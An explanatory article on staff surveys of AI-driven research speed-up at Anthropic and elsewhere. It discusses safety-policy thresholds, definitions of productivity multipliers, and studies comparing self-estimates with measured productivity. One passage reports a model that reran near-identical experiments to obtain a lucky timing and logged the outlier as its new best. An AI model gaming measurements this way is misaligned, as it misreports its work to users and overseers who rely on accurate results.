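# Staff surveys of AI-driven research speed-up: calibration and correction for employer incentives

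## Staff surveys of AI-driven research speed-up: what they ask and what they decide

In a staff survey of AI-driven research speed-up, an AI company asks its own researchers and engineers how much its AI systems increase their productivity. Respondents usually answer with a productivity multiplier, the factor by which AI raises a person's or group's output. An engineer who answers 2× means that they produce twice as much with AI as without it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published several such surveys since 2025. It has used them as evidence on whether its models have begun to speed up AI research enough that the risk needs fresh attention under its own safety policy.

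### The work and its automation

Technical staff at an AI developer fall roughly into two groups: research scientists, who propose changes to how a model learns and design experiments to test them, and research engineers, who write and repair the software that trains and runs the models. The jobs overlap a good deal. A typical project starts with an idea, such as a new way of choosing training data. Someone writes the code, tries a small version on the company's chips, works out whether the gain is real or noise, and argues for a larger run. Every step takes labour, and the experiments also take computing power, which stays scarce however fast people write code.

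AI already does some of the work of research. For *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them at length. Of those surveyed, 55% used Claude every day to debug code, 42% to understand existing code and 37% to build new features. They mostly handled high-level design themselves, as well as decisions that need knowledge of the organisation or "taste". More than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work. Automating research means increasing what can be delegated until a model carries out whole projects, from idea to checked result, with little human labour.

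Safety policies single out this kind of automation because the work produces better AI. If a model makes its developer's researchers faster, the next model comes sooner and may make them faster again. Policymakers' concern is that capabilities could then advance faster than people's ability to understand and control them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company described in April 2026 and withheld from general release, defines the threat more broadly. Its definition covers AI that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could endanger international security or upset the balance of power. These fields include AI research, energy, robotics and weapons.

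### Anthropic's capability threshold

A capability threshold is a level of AI capability or acceleration at which a developer's safety policy requires further measures or analysis. Anthropic sets its thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. As the policy stood in April 2026, a model could cross the threshold for automated research in either of two ways:

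- It could substitute for the company's entire set of research scientists and research engineers, at competitive cost.
- It could dramatically accelerate the pace of AI progress through the automation of research. Anthropic's example is a doubling, or roughly two years of progress in one.

The acceleration has to come from AI. A laboratory may also speed up because it has hired more people or bought more chips, and Anthropic did not want the threshold to trigger on those. It therefore treats overall pace as a first screen: if progress as a whole has not sped up, AI is probably not speeding it up, and if it has, someone must find out why. (The screen is not airtight, since a gain from AI could hide a slowdown from some other cause.)

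The second route concerns the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster the company's models improve because of AI. The company expects that doubling progress would take far more than doubling each person's output, so staff who answer 2× about their own productivity are not reporting that the company has reached the threshold.

Anthropic revised the threshold in July 2026 and lists the change in its August *Risk Report* (2026). *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the new test, which requires that Anthropic observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and that the acceleration be plausibly attributable to AI. "Plausibly" is a fairly low bar, and what staff say about the causes of a speed-up can help to meet it.

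### Why staff judgement came to carry more weight

Anthropic tested each new model on a suite of research tasks and tied the scores to the hours a skilled person would need. Earlier models failed these tests, which made it easy to judge whether they could accelerate research, because failure showed that they lacked abilities they would probably need to do so.

Mythos Preview scored too high for most of that evidence to remain useful. It passed the four-hour and eight-hour marks on every task, and the 40-hour mark on two of the three tasks that had one. On one task, making a piece of low-level code run faster, Anthropic counted a 300-fold speed-up as equal to 40 hours of human work, and the model reached 399-fold. The model missed the 40-hour mark only on writing a compiler, where it passed 77.2% of the complex tests and needed 90%. Testers call such a suite saturated because nearly every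 new model passes, so they learn little from a pass. Anthropic still published the scores but left them out of its decision on the threshold.

The main remaining evidence was the trend in benchmark scores over time, which Anthropic called noisy and backward-looking, and reports from staff who had used the model, which it called "inherently subjective, and not necessarily reliable".

The company nonetheless based its decision mainly on the second kind. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who makes these decisions, had talked to employees and watched the work, and judged that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing research staff, especially senior ones.

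There is a reasonable case for relying on people here, because users see failures that may not show up in a score. In one example Anthropic published, a user asked the model to optimise some code. After finishing, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code, to get a lucky measurement. It recorded an outlier of 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although the stable median in its own notes was about 7.58. A test that kept only the best time would have counted this as an improvement.

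### The record of surveys

All the polls in the table are Anthropic's. A gain of 100% is a multiplier of 2×, so a mean gain of 152% is 2.52×, which is easy to misread as 1.52× when comparing the polls.

| Date and model | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | 132 engineers and researchers | Share of work that uses Claude, and the productivity gain from it | 59% of work; average gain 50% (1.5×) |
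| November 2025, probably Opus 4.5 | Heavy users | Own productivity gain | Median 2×; mean above 3× |
| February 2026, Opus 4.6 | 16 staff | Own productivity gain | 30% to 700% (1.3× to 8×); median 100% (2×); mean 152% (2.52×) |
| April 2026, Mythos Preview, replacement survey | 18 staff | Could the model replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer? | 1 said it already could; 4 gave it a 50% chance after three months of work on the software around it |
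| April 2026, Mythos Preview, productivity poll | Technical staff, about 130 by METR's count | Productivity gain compared with no AI at all | Geometric mean about 4× |

The results rise from 1.5× to 4× in eight months, but they don't form a single trend because the samples differ. Part of the rise is probably real, since the models improved a great deal. The first poll reached staff across the company through internal channels and direct outreach, while the second included only heavy users, who presumably gain more than their colleagues. (The second poll's figures come from a forum post by wunan, who took them from a system card, most likely the one for Opus 4.5.) Even in the first poll, 14% of respondents put their gain above 100%, which is twice the average gain.

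In the 2025 study, respondents also said that a year earlier they had used Claude in 28% of their work and gained 20% in productivity from it. They gave both years' figures in the same survey, so the earlier figures are from memory. Anthropic found rough support in its records, which showed a 67% rise in code changes merged per engineer per day when its engineers adopted Claude Code, its programming tool. Respondents estimated that 27% of their AI-assisted work would not have happened without AI. Such work adds to output without saving time, and it is unclear whether a question about "productivity" covers it.

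The Opus 4.6 poll covered 16 people, a small sample for the use Anthropic made of it. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, reviewed the company's argument and judged that the survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its size and framing (METR 2026). The wide spread of the answers also weakens the evidence. If only one person answered 700%, leaving that person out would cut the mean gain from 152% to about 115%.

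The two Mythos Preview polls address different halves of the threshold. The replacement survey covers substitution, but at a much lower bar than the policy, since a company can replace its entry-level staff long before it can replace everyone. Respondents said the model's weaknesses included managing week-long ambiguous tasks, understanding the organisation's priorities, taste, and checking its own work. Anthropic did not discuss the few positive answers with respondents this time, but suspected that doing so would have left even fewer, as it had with the previous model.

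The productivity poll concerns acceleration. Anthropic wrote that it took the 4× figure seriously and found it consistent with its own experience, but estimated that the figure amounted to less than a doubling of progress. In both cases, the survey supported a conclusion the company based mainly on other grounds.

Later figures are harder to compare with the earlier ones. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, mentioned in November 2026 that Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12× from internal models. The figure comes without a sample, question wording or spread, so it is closer to a rumour than a survey result. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites speed-ups of at least 1.5× from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7× from the system card for a Haiku model. These describe the pace of progress rather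 than staff output, so comparing them with the 4× from April would wrongly suggest that AI had become less useful.

Official estimates of the speed-up have moved very close to a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged in its public August report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

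METR also spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR examined records including employee surveys, interviewed roughly 15 staff, and found, as its central result, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative, so the public can check only part of the reasoning. METR takes no payment for such work, though *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that AI companies give it access to their models.

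That same month, Anthropic wrote in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. But Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not trigger the threshold, and Mowshowitz (2026) objects to that decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. A modest error in staff estimates mattered little when everyone put the acceleration far below two, but the central estimates are now about 1.9 or 2, so the same error can change whether the threshold is judged to be met.

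### How to average multipliers

Anthropic summarised the 4× poll with a geometric mean. To find it, multiply the *n* answers together and take the *n*th root, or equivalently average their logarithms and convert back:

*G* = (*x*₁ × *x*₂ × … × *x*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

Suppose four people answer 1×, 2×, 4× and 32×. The product is 256 and its fourth root is 4, so the geometric mean is 4×. The arithmetic mean is 9.75×, more than double what three of the four people reported. The geometric mean suits multipliers because it treats doubling and halving as equal and opposite. If one person reports 2× and another reports 0.5×, the geometric mean is 1×, or no change, while the arithmetic mean is 1.25×.

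The 2.52× figure for Opus 4.6 is an arithmetic mean, while the figure of about 4× for Mythos Preview is a geometric mean, which is never larger than the arithmetic mean of the same answers. Comparing the two therefore understates the rise in what people reported, though the change of sample could have raised or lowered the later figure.

A geometric mean reduces the effect of one extreme answer, but it cannot remove a bias shared by all respondents. If everyone reports double their true multiplier, the geometric mean also doubles, whether 16 people answer or 1,600.

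### Calibration, expert elicitation and two kinds of bias

Calibration is agreement between stated estimates or probabilities and what people later find. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days they gave a 70% chance of rain. Similarly, someone who gives 90% ranges for many quantities is well calibrated if about nine in ten of those ranges contain the true value. A single headline multiplier has no range, so it can't be tested in this second way.

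Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining numerical judgements, with their uncertainty, from knowledgeable people. For example, an agency estimating how likely a dam is to overflow in the next century might ask several hydrologists separately for a best estimate and a range. It would then let them compare reasons, collect their revised figures and combine those using a rule it fixed in advance. Asking an engineer for one number on a form lacks most of this structure, even if the engineer is an expert.

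Cognitive bias is sincere error in judgement. For example, an engineer might remember how easy it felt to have a model write a program in two minutes, forget the afternoon they spent repairing it, and report a large gain that they believe is real. METR found a similar error in a trial where experienced developers, working on code they knew well, overestimated how much AI had helped them.

Motivational bias is the distortion of an answer by what the respondent or sponsor wants to be true or wants others to believe. An engineer who privately estimates their gain at 4× might report 2× because a higher figure could delay a launch. Telling that engineer how inaccurate past estimates were would do little good, since they already know their number is wrong.

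## Deciding what the multiplier measures

The question "how much more productive are you with AI?" has several correct answers, which can differ widely for the same person in the same week. Even a researcher with perfect self-knowledge and no reason to bias the answer could not give a single correct number.

Anthropic's 4× for Mythos Preview has this problem. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt complained that Anthropic had published neither the question nor how long people spent on it. On one natural reading, a 4× speed-up would have shortened his median forecast for an AI that automates coding from four years away to about 1.3. He thought 4× was very unlikely to be true in that sense and put the real figure at roughly 1.55×. On other readings, 4× would be much less remarkable.

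### The competing definitions

The speed multiplier is how many times longer a given set of tasks would take without AI. It depends heavily on which tasks are in the set. Greenblatt's "current work acceleration" is the speed multiplier for all the work a company actually did last week.

The value multiplier is how many times more valuable a person's total output is with AI than it would be without. It accounts for the different tasks the person would have spent the week on without AI.

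Serial labour acceleration is the reading of the multiplier that alarmed Greenblatt. It is how many times faster staff would have to be at all activities, without AI, to be as useful as they are now with it. At 4×, a company would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having staff who do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking, without burning out.

Parallel labour acceleration measures the benefit of AI in extra staff rather than extra speed. It is how many times larger the company would have to be to match its current progress without AI, if the added staff had the same mix of skills and knowledge as the current staff. Extra people have to coordinate, and they can't start a step that depends on an unfinished one, so Redwood Research treats a given factor of extra staff as much less useful than the same factor of extra speed. The same benefit from AI therefore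 gives a higher parallel figure than a serial one.

The share of work done by AI is a separate measure, which Greenblatt finds hard to convert into any of the others. If AI writes 90% of a company's code, the gain may be less than 10×, because people may still spend most of their time deciding what to write and checking it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose tracking automation through records of how researchers spend their time, how many researchers a company employs, and how much of its research budget goes on computing power. They include staff-reported productivity among their 14 metrics, but leave the design of the questions to future work.

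Output volume is easy to confuse with all of these. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, a questionnaire for its own staff, asks separately about time spent, output volume (lines of code, documents, plots) and the percentage of work that involves Claude. Separating them is sensible, though none of the three measures value. Anthropic's contributors merged 8× as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) inferred from this that coding agents had raised researchers' effective output by more than 2×, assuming that new code is as good per line as old code. He did not infer 8×, because coding is only part of the job.

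Each of these measures also needs a baseline. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a script for training a model. Those randomly assigned the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8×. The baseline here is an older AI model, so the result isn't comparable to a multiplier that uses work without AI as its baseline.

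The progress multiplier measures how much faster the company's models improve, not how much faster its staff work. Mowshowitz reports that METR estimated progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, with a range of about 1.3× to 3×, and thought AI probably accounted for most of the increase. People confuse faster progress with faster labour even when asked about progress. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, asked frontier AI researchers how much AI assistance was multiplying algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in the methods for building models. The survey figure was 1.2×, but other answers from at least two respondents suggested that they had not distinguished the two. The group's own published estimate for the period was lower, at 1.05×, partly because it used a later baseline.

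### One week, several multipliers

Suppose a researcher works 40 hours and spends one of them using AI to build an interactive dashboard for their data, which would have taken 20 hours by hand. AI doesn't help with the other 39 hours of work. The dashboard is nice to have but hardly matters to the project, and the researcher values it as much as two hours of ordinary work. Without AI, they would have skipped the dashboard and done 40 hours of ordinary work.

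| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Speed multiplier, on the tasks they would do without AI | 40 ÷ 40 | 1× |
| Value multiplier | (39 + 2) ÷ 40 | 1.025× |
| Speed multiplier, on the tasks they did with AI | (39 + 20) ÷ 40 | 1.475× |
| Share of work done by AI, by hours on the clock | 1 ÷ 40 | 2.5% |
| Share of work done by AI, by hours needed without it | 20 ÷ 59 | 34% |

All five results are correct. Serial labour acceleration would be about 1.025× if extra hours of ordinary work were as valuable as existing ones, and somewhat higher if they were worth less.

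The gap widens as the researcher uses AI more. With ten such dashboards in a week, the speed multiplier on the tasks they did is (30 + 200) ÷ 40, or 5.75×, while the value multiplier is (30 + 20) ÷ 40, or 1.25×. The researcher could honestly report being almost six times as productive, even though the week's work was worth a quarter more than it would have been without AI.

In this example, the value multiplier must lie between 1× and 1.475× for a researcher who chooses sensibly. If the dashboard had been worth more than 20 hours of ordinary work, the researcher should have built it by hand long ago, and if it had been worth less than one hour, they should not have built it even with AI. A researcher who misjudges and builds a dashboard worth only half an hour ends the week slightly worse off, at 0.99×, but has the same speed multiplier as before.

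### Substitution towards cheap tasks

Economists call this kind of shift substitution: when something becomes cheaper, people buy more of it, and here the price is time. METR (2026) put the consequence as an inequality:

speed-up on old tasks ≤ gain in value ≤ speed-up on new tasks

Old tasks are those a person would do in a typical day without AI, and new tasks are those they choose once AI is available, including any they still do by hand. The proof assumes that people divide their time to get the most value, and that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. Suppose AI lets someone finish their old tasks 1.5 times as fast. They could then do 1.5 times as much of the same work, so their best choice with AI must be worth at least 1.5 times as much as before. Now suppose their new tasks would take three times as long without AI. They could still have done a third of each without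 it, so their best choice without AI was worth at least a third of what they produce now, and the gain in value can't exceed 3×.

METR gives the example of an engineer who divides an eight-hour day equally between documents and pull requests (packaged changes to a code base). Each takes an hour without AI. If AI halves the time for a pull request, the engineer's daily output goes from four documents and four pull requests to four documents and eight pull requests. The old tasks would now take six hours instead of eight, a speed-up of 1.33×. The new ones would have taken 12 hours without AI, a speed-up of 1.5×. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises by a factor of 1.41. These figures are close together because AI changed the time per task only modestly. When METR assumed that a pull request takes five hours without AI and one with it, the speed-up was 1.67×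 on the old tasks and 3× on the new ones, and value rose by a factor of 2.24.

The speed-up on new tasks can exceed the gain in value by any amount. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) describe "Cadillac tasks", which a person would never have done when they took a long time but does often once AI has made them quick. One of the two researchers began building personal apps when a Claude model could produce a working one in a single attempt. Work that would have taken months now took minutes, which felt like an enormous gain. But he had built almost no apps like these before, which is evidence that they were worth little relative to the effort.

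In *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (2026), METR economist Tom Cunningham gives a similar case from his own work. He imagines spending five minutes a day with ChatGPT on literature reviews that would have taken eight hours by hand, so that he would appear to do 16 hours of work in an eight-hour day. He guesses that his real gain from AI is much less than a doubling, because AI mostly speeds up things he would not otherwise spend time on.

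A surveyor might hope to avoid the problem by asking what share of people's time goes on AI-assisted tasks and how much faster those tasks are, then combining the answers. This doesn't work without knowing how readily people substitute. If *s* is the share of time the tasks took before AI, *β* the speed-up on them, and *ε* the elasticity of substitution (how readily people move between these tasks and others), then total output rises by a factor of

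((1 − *s*) + *s* × *β*^(*ε* − 1))^(1/(*ε* − 1))

For *ε* = 1 this becomes *β* to the power *s*. Cunningham works out the gain from a 5× speed-up on tasks that take 10% of a person's time:

| Substitution between AI-assisted tasks and others | Gain if 10% was the share before AI | Gain if 10% is the share with AI |
|---|---|---|
| None (*ε* = 0) | 8.7% | 40% |
| Moderate (*ε* = 1) | 17.5% | 17.5% |
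| Strong (*ε* = 2) | 40% | 8.7% |

The same pair of answers can therefore mean a gain of 9% or 40%. Staff who report how they work now give the share with AI, and if substitution is strong, using that share overstates the gain.

Time savings on individual tasks can overstate the gain in productivity. METR (2026) analysed transcripts from seven of its technical staff in January 2026 and estimated that they completed tasks assisted by Claude Code 1.5 to 13 times as fast as they would have without it. The analyst believed that the staff's true productivity multipliers were substantially lower, and treated the time savings as a soft upper limit.

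The inequality can fail in practice. People divide their time according to how much they think AI helps, and they may be wrong. They may also use AI where it slows them down today because they expect to learn from it, or they may have little incentive to be productive. METR accepts that these factors could even make the speed-up lower on new tasks than on old ones. I still expect a question about speed to overstate value in most staff surveys.

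### When AI makes valuable work possible

Sometimes the dashboard is the most important thing the researcher did all week. Suppose AI reads 100,000 records from a training run and finds a fault that nobody would have found by hand. The question "How long would this have taken without AI?" then has no sensible answer. A respondent may write an enormous number, or leave the task out because it wasn't an option before. If they leave it out, the speed multiplier misses the main benefit, and the value multiplier could be far higher.

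Better work on the same task causes a milder version of the problem. Some developers in a later METR trial reported that their code quality, or how much testing and documentation they did, depended on whether they could use AI. METR (2026) warned that time differences in that trial may not represent differences in value, because the type of task had also shifted.

Serial labour acceleration handles this better than speed does, though not perfectly. A commenter on the Redwood Research post pointed out that people who were merely faster would still write less code than people with AI, and do more of other things, because writing code by hand would still take a lot of time relative to other tasks. Anyone estimating the multiplier therefore has to judge when two different mixes of work are equally useful, which is hard to do on a survey form.

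### METR's survey of 349 technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers about both speed and value. They included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. METR found them mainly through GitHub, university and conference directories, X, its own staff and their professional networks. About 2% of the people it emailed responded, but the response rate was much higher among its staff and their contacts. It paid about 70% of participants an average of $200. People with strong views on AI may well have been more likely to finish a long survey about it, so the results do not represent technical workers in general, let alone the staff of a leading AI developer.

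One question asked about speed. The other three approached value from different directions, and the Financial Times' *Are we thinking about AI and productivity all wrong?* prints their wording. In paraphrase:

- How many copies of you, equally skilled but without AI, would your team need to hire to replace you?
- How many months would you have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
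- What fraction of the value you now deliver could you still produce if AI tools became unavailable?

The median speed multiplier was 3×. The median value multipliers ranged from 1.4× to 2×, and the fraction question apparently produced the lowest answers. The newspaper gives 1.6× for that question, but as an average. On one of the value questions, respondents put their multiplier at 1.3× for March 2025 and 2× for March 2026, and forecast it for the following year.

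The difference between speed and value is in the direction METR expected, but smaller. Its researchers had imagined academics using AI to build small websites that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Spending four hours of a 40-hour week this way would give a speed multiplier of 0.9 + (0.1 × 30), or 3.9×, before counting any other benefit. Either fewer people had shifted their work in this way than the researchers expected, or respondents did not do the calculation the speed question asks for.

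Answers to the value questions were also inconsistent with one another. METR meant the fraction and months questions to give roughly reciprocal answers, since someone who could deliver half the value without AI should need two months to match one month with AI, but the answers differed noticeably. Diminishing returns might explain part of the difference, because if a second month of work adds less value than the first, that person would need more than two months. METR had also expected higher answers to the copies question than to the months question, because copies have to coordinate, but saw no clear sign of this.

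METR used such comparisons to check the data. It gave each response points for anomalies, such as claiming more experience with AI agents than with AI tools of any kind, or giving speed and value answers that pointed in opposite directions. It removed the ten worst of 359 responses. Only about a third had no anomalies, and the most common anomaly was a breakdown of working time that added up to an impossible total. Answers to the value questions correlated moderately, which is mildly reassuring, but respondents may have guessed that METR would compare their answers, and consistent answers can still be wrong. The speed median is less reliable than the value medians because it can change with how strictly METR filters the data.

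METR's own staff gave the lowest value multipliers of any group it examined. They know METR's earlier finding that developers overestimate how much AI helps them, and may have corrected their answers towards the truth, or overcorrected. Their answers could also be accurate, and lower because they have different tasks or are less free to switch to tasks where AI adds a lot of value. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. The survey can't show which is right, because nobody measured the staff's output.

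Seven of the 349 respondents, too few to affect the median much, gave answers of 10× or more on at least two of the value questions, and METR looked at each in detail. It could see public work by two and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Two more made claims that did not fit METR's sense of what AI agents can do. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought this was better described as more or faster output than as more valuable output. The other two had given too little information to judge.

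METR also tried to put a price on AI access using willingness to accept, the smallest payment for which a person would give something up. The median respondent said they would sacrifice 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, which looks broadly compatible with a large gain in value. METR considers the evidence weak. It had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate salaries from each person's employer and location, and some respondents named sums above their entire estimated pay. Employees also have little reason to pay for tools that mostly benefit their employer. METR suggests asking employers instead, and taking away some respondents' access for a month so that the answers have consequences.

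### A question to ask

For tracking research speed-up, METR recommends asking about value, and would rather put the question to managers or productivity researchers than to individual staff. Its months question is the best starting point, I think, because the answer is already a multiplier and it comes close to serial labour acceleration for one person. It needs an explicit baseline and a reminder that the tasks could change:

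> Think of everything you delivered last month. Suppose you had worked without any AI tools and could have chosen different tasks. How many months would you have needed to produce work that was just as valuable to the company's AI research?

An answer of 2 means 2×. Asking which of last month's tasks the respondent would have skipped without AI, and what those tasks were worth, would also help, since Cunningham suggests comparing the tasks people would choose with and without AI. The added clauses are untested, so a surveyor should first try them on a few colleagues and ask those colleagues to explain their answers.

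The question has known weaknesses, since value is harder to judge than time and it isn't obvious whose judgement counts. A Financial Times columnist tried METR's wording on his own job and thought he would have needed about an extra week to match the month's work without AI, a multiplier of 1.25×. But he considered only three of those five days critical to the quality of his output, and suspected that readers would not have missed the rest. Counting only those three days in a 20-day working month gives 1.15×.

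Unlike extra speed, extra months bring extra computing power. A researcher who imagines two months of work without AI may include two months of experiments on the company's chips, and will then give a lower figure than their serial labour acceleration. Where experiments are the bottleneck, the question should fix the total computing budget at last month's level.

Individual gains also don't simply add up. The columnist's colleague objected that people in a company depend on one another, and cited data on 22,000 developers from Faros, a software company. The developers were producing more code, but it spent longer in review and testing, and incidents had tripled relative to a baseline of low AI use. An engineer who truthfully reports a 2× speed-up may be shifting some of the work to whoever reviews the code.

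## How far self-estimates have missed measured productivity

A well-worded question helps only if people can answer it accurately. Testing this requires an estimate and a measurement from the same people, and very few researchers have collected both. When METR (2026) published its survey of technical workers in May, it knew of only one study with survey answers and field-experiment results for the same population and metric. That study was its own trial from early 2025, which is now old because the participants mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

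### METR's trial of early 2025

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on their usual open-source projects. The developers had contributed to these projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged about 1.1 million lines of code and had strict quality standards.

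Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Because developers listed their tasks before the coin flip, the trial largely avoided the problem of people switching to tasks that AI makes quicker. After the study, developers estimated how much AI had changed their completion times overall.

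They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

| Source of the figure | Effect of AI on completion time | Equivalent speed multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecasts | 24% less | 1.32× |
| Developers' estimates afterwards | 20% less | 1.25× |
| Forecasts by 34 economics experts | 39% less | 1.64× |
| Forecasts by 54 machine learning experts | 38% less | 1.61× |
| Measurement | 19% more (95% interval: 2% to 39% more) | 0.84× (0.72× to 0.98×) |

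The developers' final estimate was about 1.5 times the measured multiplier, but a sample of 16 people is a weak basis for using this ratio as a correction factor. Their estimates barely changed after they had worked both with and without AI. Forecasts by the machine learning experts, some of whom worked at leading AI companies, were further off, even though most forecasters could earn up to $50 for accuracy.

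The measured times also came from the developers, who recorded how long they spent on each task. Becker and colleagues checked these records against screen recordings. On the tasks where they could compare the two, the screen recordings showed a 25% slowdown and the developers' records showed 24%. The developers recorded task times fairly accurately, but their overall impression of AI's effect contradicted those records. This is a reason for staff surveys to trust time logs more than people's recollections of how much AI sped them up.

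To estimate the effect, the researchers fitted the equation

log *T* = *α* + *β* × AI + *δ* × log *F* + error

where *T* is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 if not, and *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The change in time is *e*^*β* − 1. Including the forecast adjusts for difficulty, which mattered because the coin flips happened to send slightly harder tasks to the AI group. Without that adjustment, the average time was 34% longer with AI.

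The slowdown is not certain. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reanalyses the data with a method suited to small samples and finds an interval for the effect that just includes zero. A LessWrong post, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, puts the probability of a slowdown between 66% and 79%, after allowing for how much results might vary between repeated trials. The overestimate is more certain, because developers who thought AI had saved them 20% of their time would still have been wrong by a wide margin if it had made no difference.

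### Ranking tasks and judging AI

The same developers were good at predicting which tasks would take longest. The correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it, where 1 is a perfect rising line and 0 is no linear relationship. Forecasts therefore accounted for roughly 41% and 35% of the variation in actual times (the squares of the correlations), which is respectable for software work.

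Developers' forecasts can correlate highly with actual task times and still be far off about how much time AI saves. Suppose a developer forecasts that three tasks will take 1, 2 and 4 hours with AI, but they take 1.5, 3 and 6. The correlation is perfect, although every forecast is a third too low. If the developer knows that the same tasks would have taken 1.3, 2.6 and 5.2 hours without AI, they expect AI to save 23% of their time, but it adds 15%.

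Older psychological research on self-assessment mostly covers a different question, which is whether people who rate themselves higher than others also perform better. *Validity of Self-Evaluation of Ability* (Mabe and West, 1982) pooled 55 studies and found an average correlation of 0.29 between people's ratings of their abilities and their performance. *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined 22 meta-analyses and also found an average of 0.29. At that correlation, self-ratings account for about 8% of the variation in performance, and someone whose self-rating is one standard deviation above average will typically perform only about 0.29 standard deviations above average.

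If a similar pattern holds for answers about AI, an engineer who reports a 6× speed-up probably does gain more than a colleague who reports 2×, but the expected difference between their gains is much smaller than the difference between their answers. A well-designed survey might do better, since Zell and Krizan found that self-ratings matched performance more closely when the rating was specific and the task was familiar. But estimating a speed-up may be harder than rating an ability, because it requires people to imagine a month of work under different conditions.

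These correlations also can't show whether a survey's average is too high, since doubling every answer would leave them unchanged.

### The second trial and the developers who dropped out

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and explained why they considered them unreliable.

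With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. These are speed multipliers of about 1.22× and 1.04×, but both intervals include no effect. *Counting the Bandages* uses a different statistical method and estimates a 25% saving for the returning developers, so the estimate also depends on the method.

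The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. More of them declined to take part because the trial would have denied them AI on half their tasks. Of those who did take part, between 30% and 50% told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse.

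Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take the same time without AI, and AI saves 10% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two. The average saving is 26%, but if the developer withholds those two tasks from the trial, it will measure a saving of only 10%.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound. That seems likely, but the argument relies partly on developers knowing which tasks AI would speed up most, and the first trial is a reason to doubt that they know this precisely.

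Measuring time also became harder because some developers worked on a second task while an AI agent did the first, and had trouble saying how long each had taken. METR mentions that some participants reported very high speed-ups but gives no group average to compare with the measured times, so the second trial can't show whether the gap between perceived and measured speed-up has narrowed.

### Experiments on simple tasks

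Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026, *The efficiency-gain illusion*) ran three preregistered experiments with a much larger sample of 2,691 participants in the United States. They used 24 tasks that people could do unaided in under five minutes, such as adding numbers, correcting a spelling error or writing a thank-you note.

In the experiment on time savings, 600 people predicted how much time and mental effort tasks would take. The researchers randomly assigned another 1,001 people to do the tasks alone or with a chatbot based on GPT-4o.

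| Average per task | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| Time with AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Equivalent speed multiplier | 2.3× | 1.09× |
| Reduction in effort, on a seven-point scale | 0.90 | 0.62 |

Participants predicted their unaided times well. Nearly all the error was in their predictions about AI, which took twice as long to use as they expected. This error was also larger than people's usual optimism about getting help. When participants imagined help from a highly intelligent person, they predicted a saving of only about 11 seconds. The measured saving from AI was 7.5 seconds, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. On the easier versions of the tasks, AI made people ten seconds slower.

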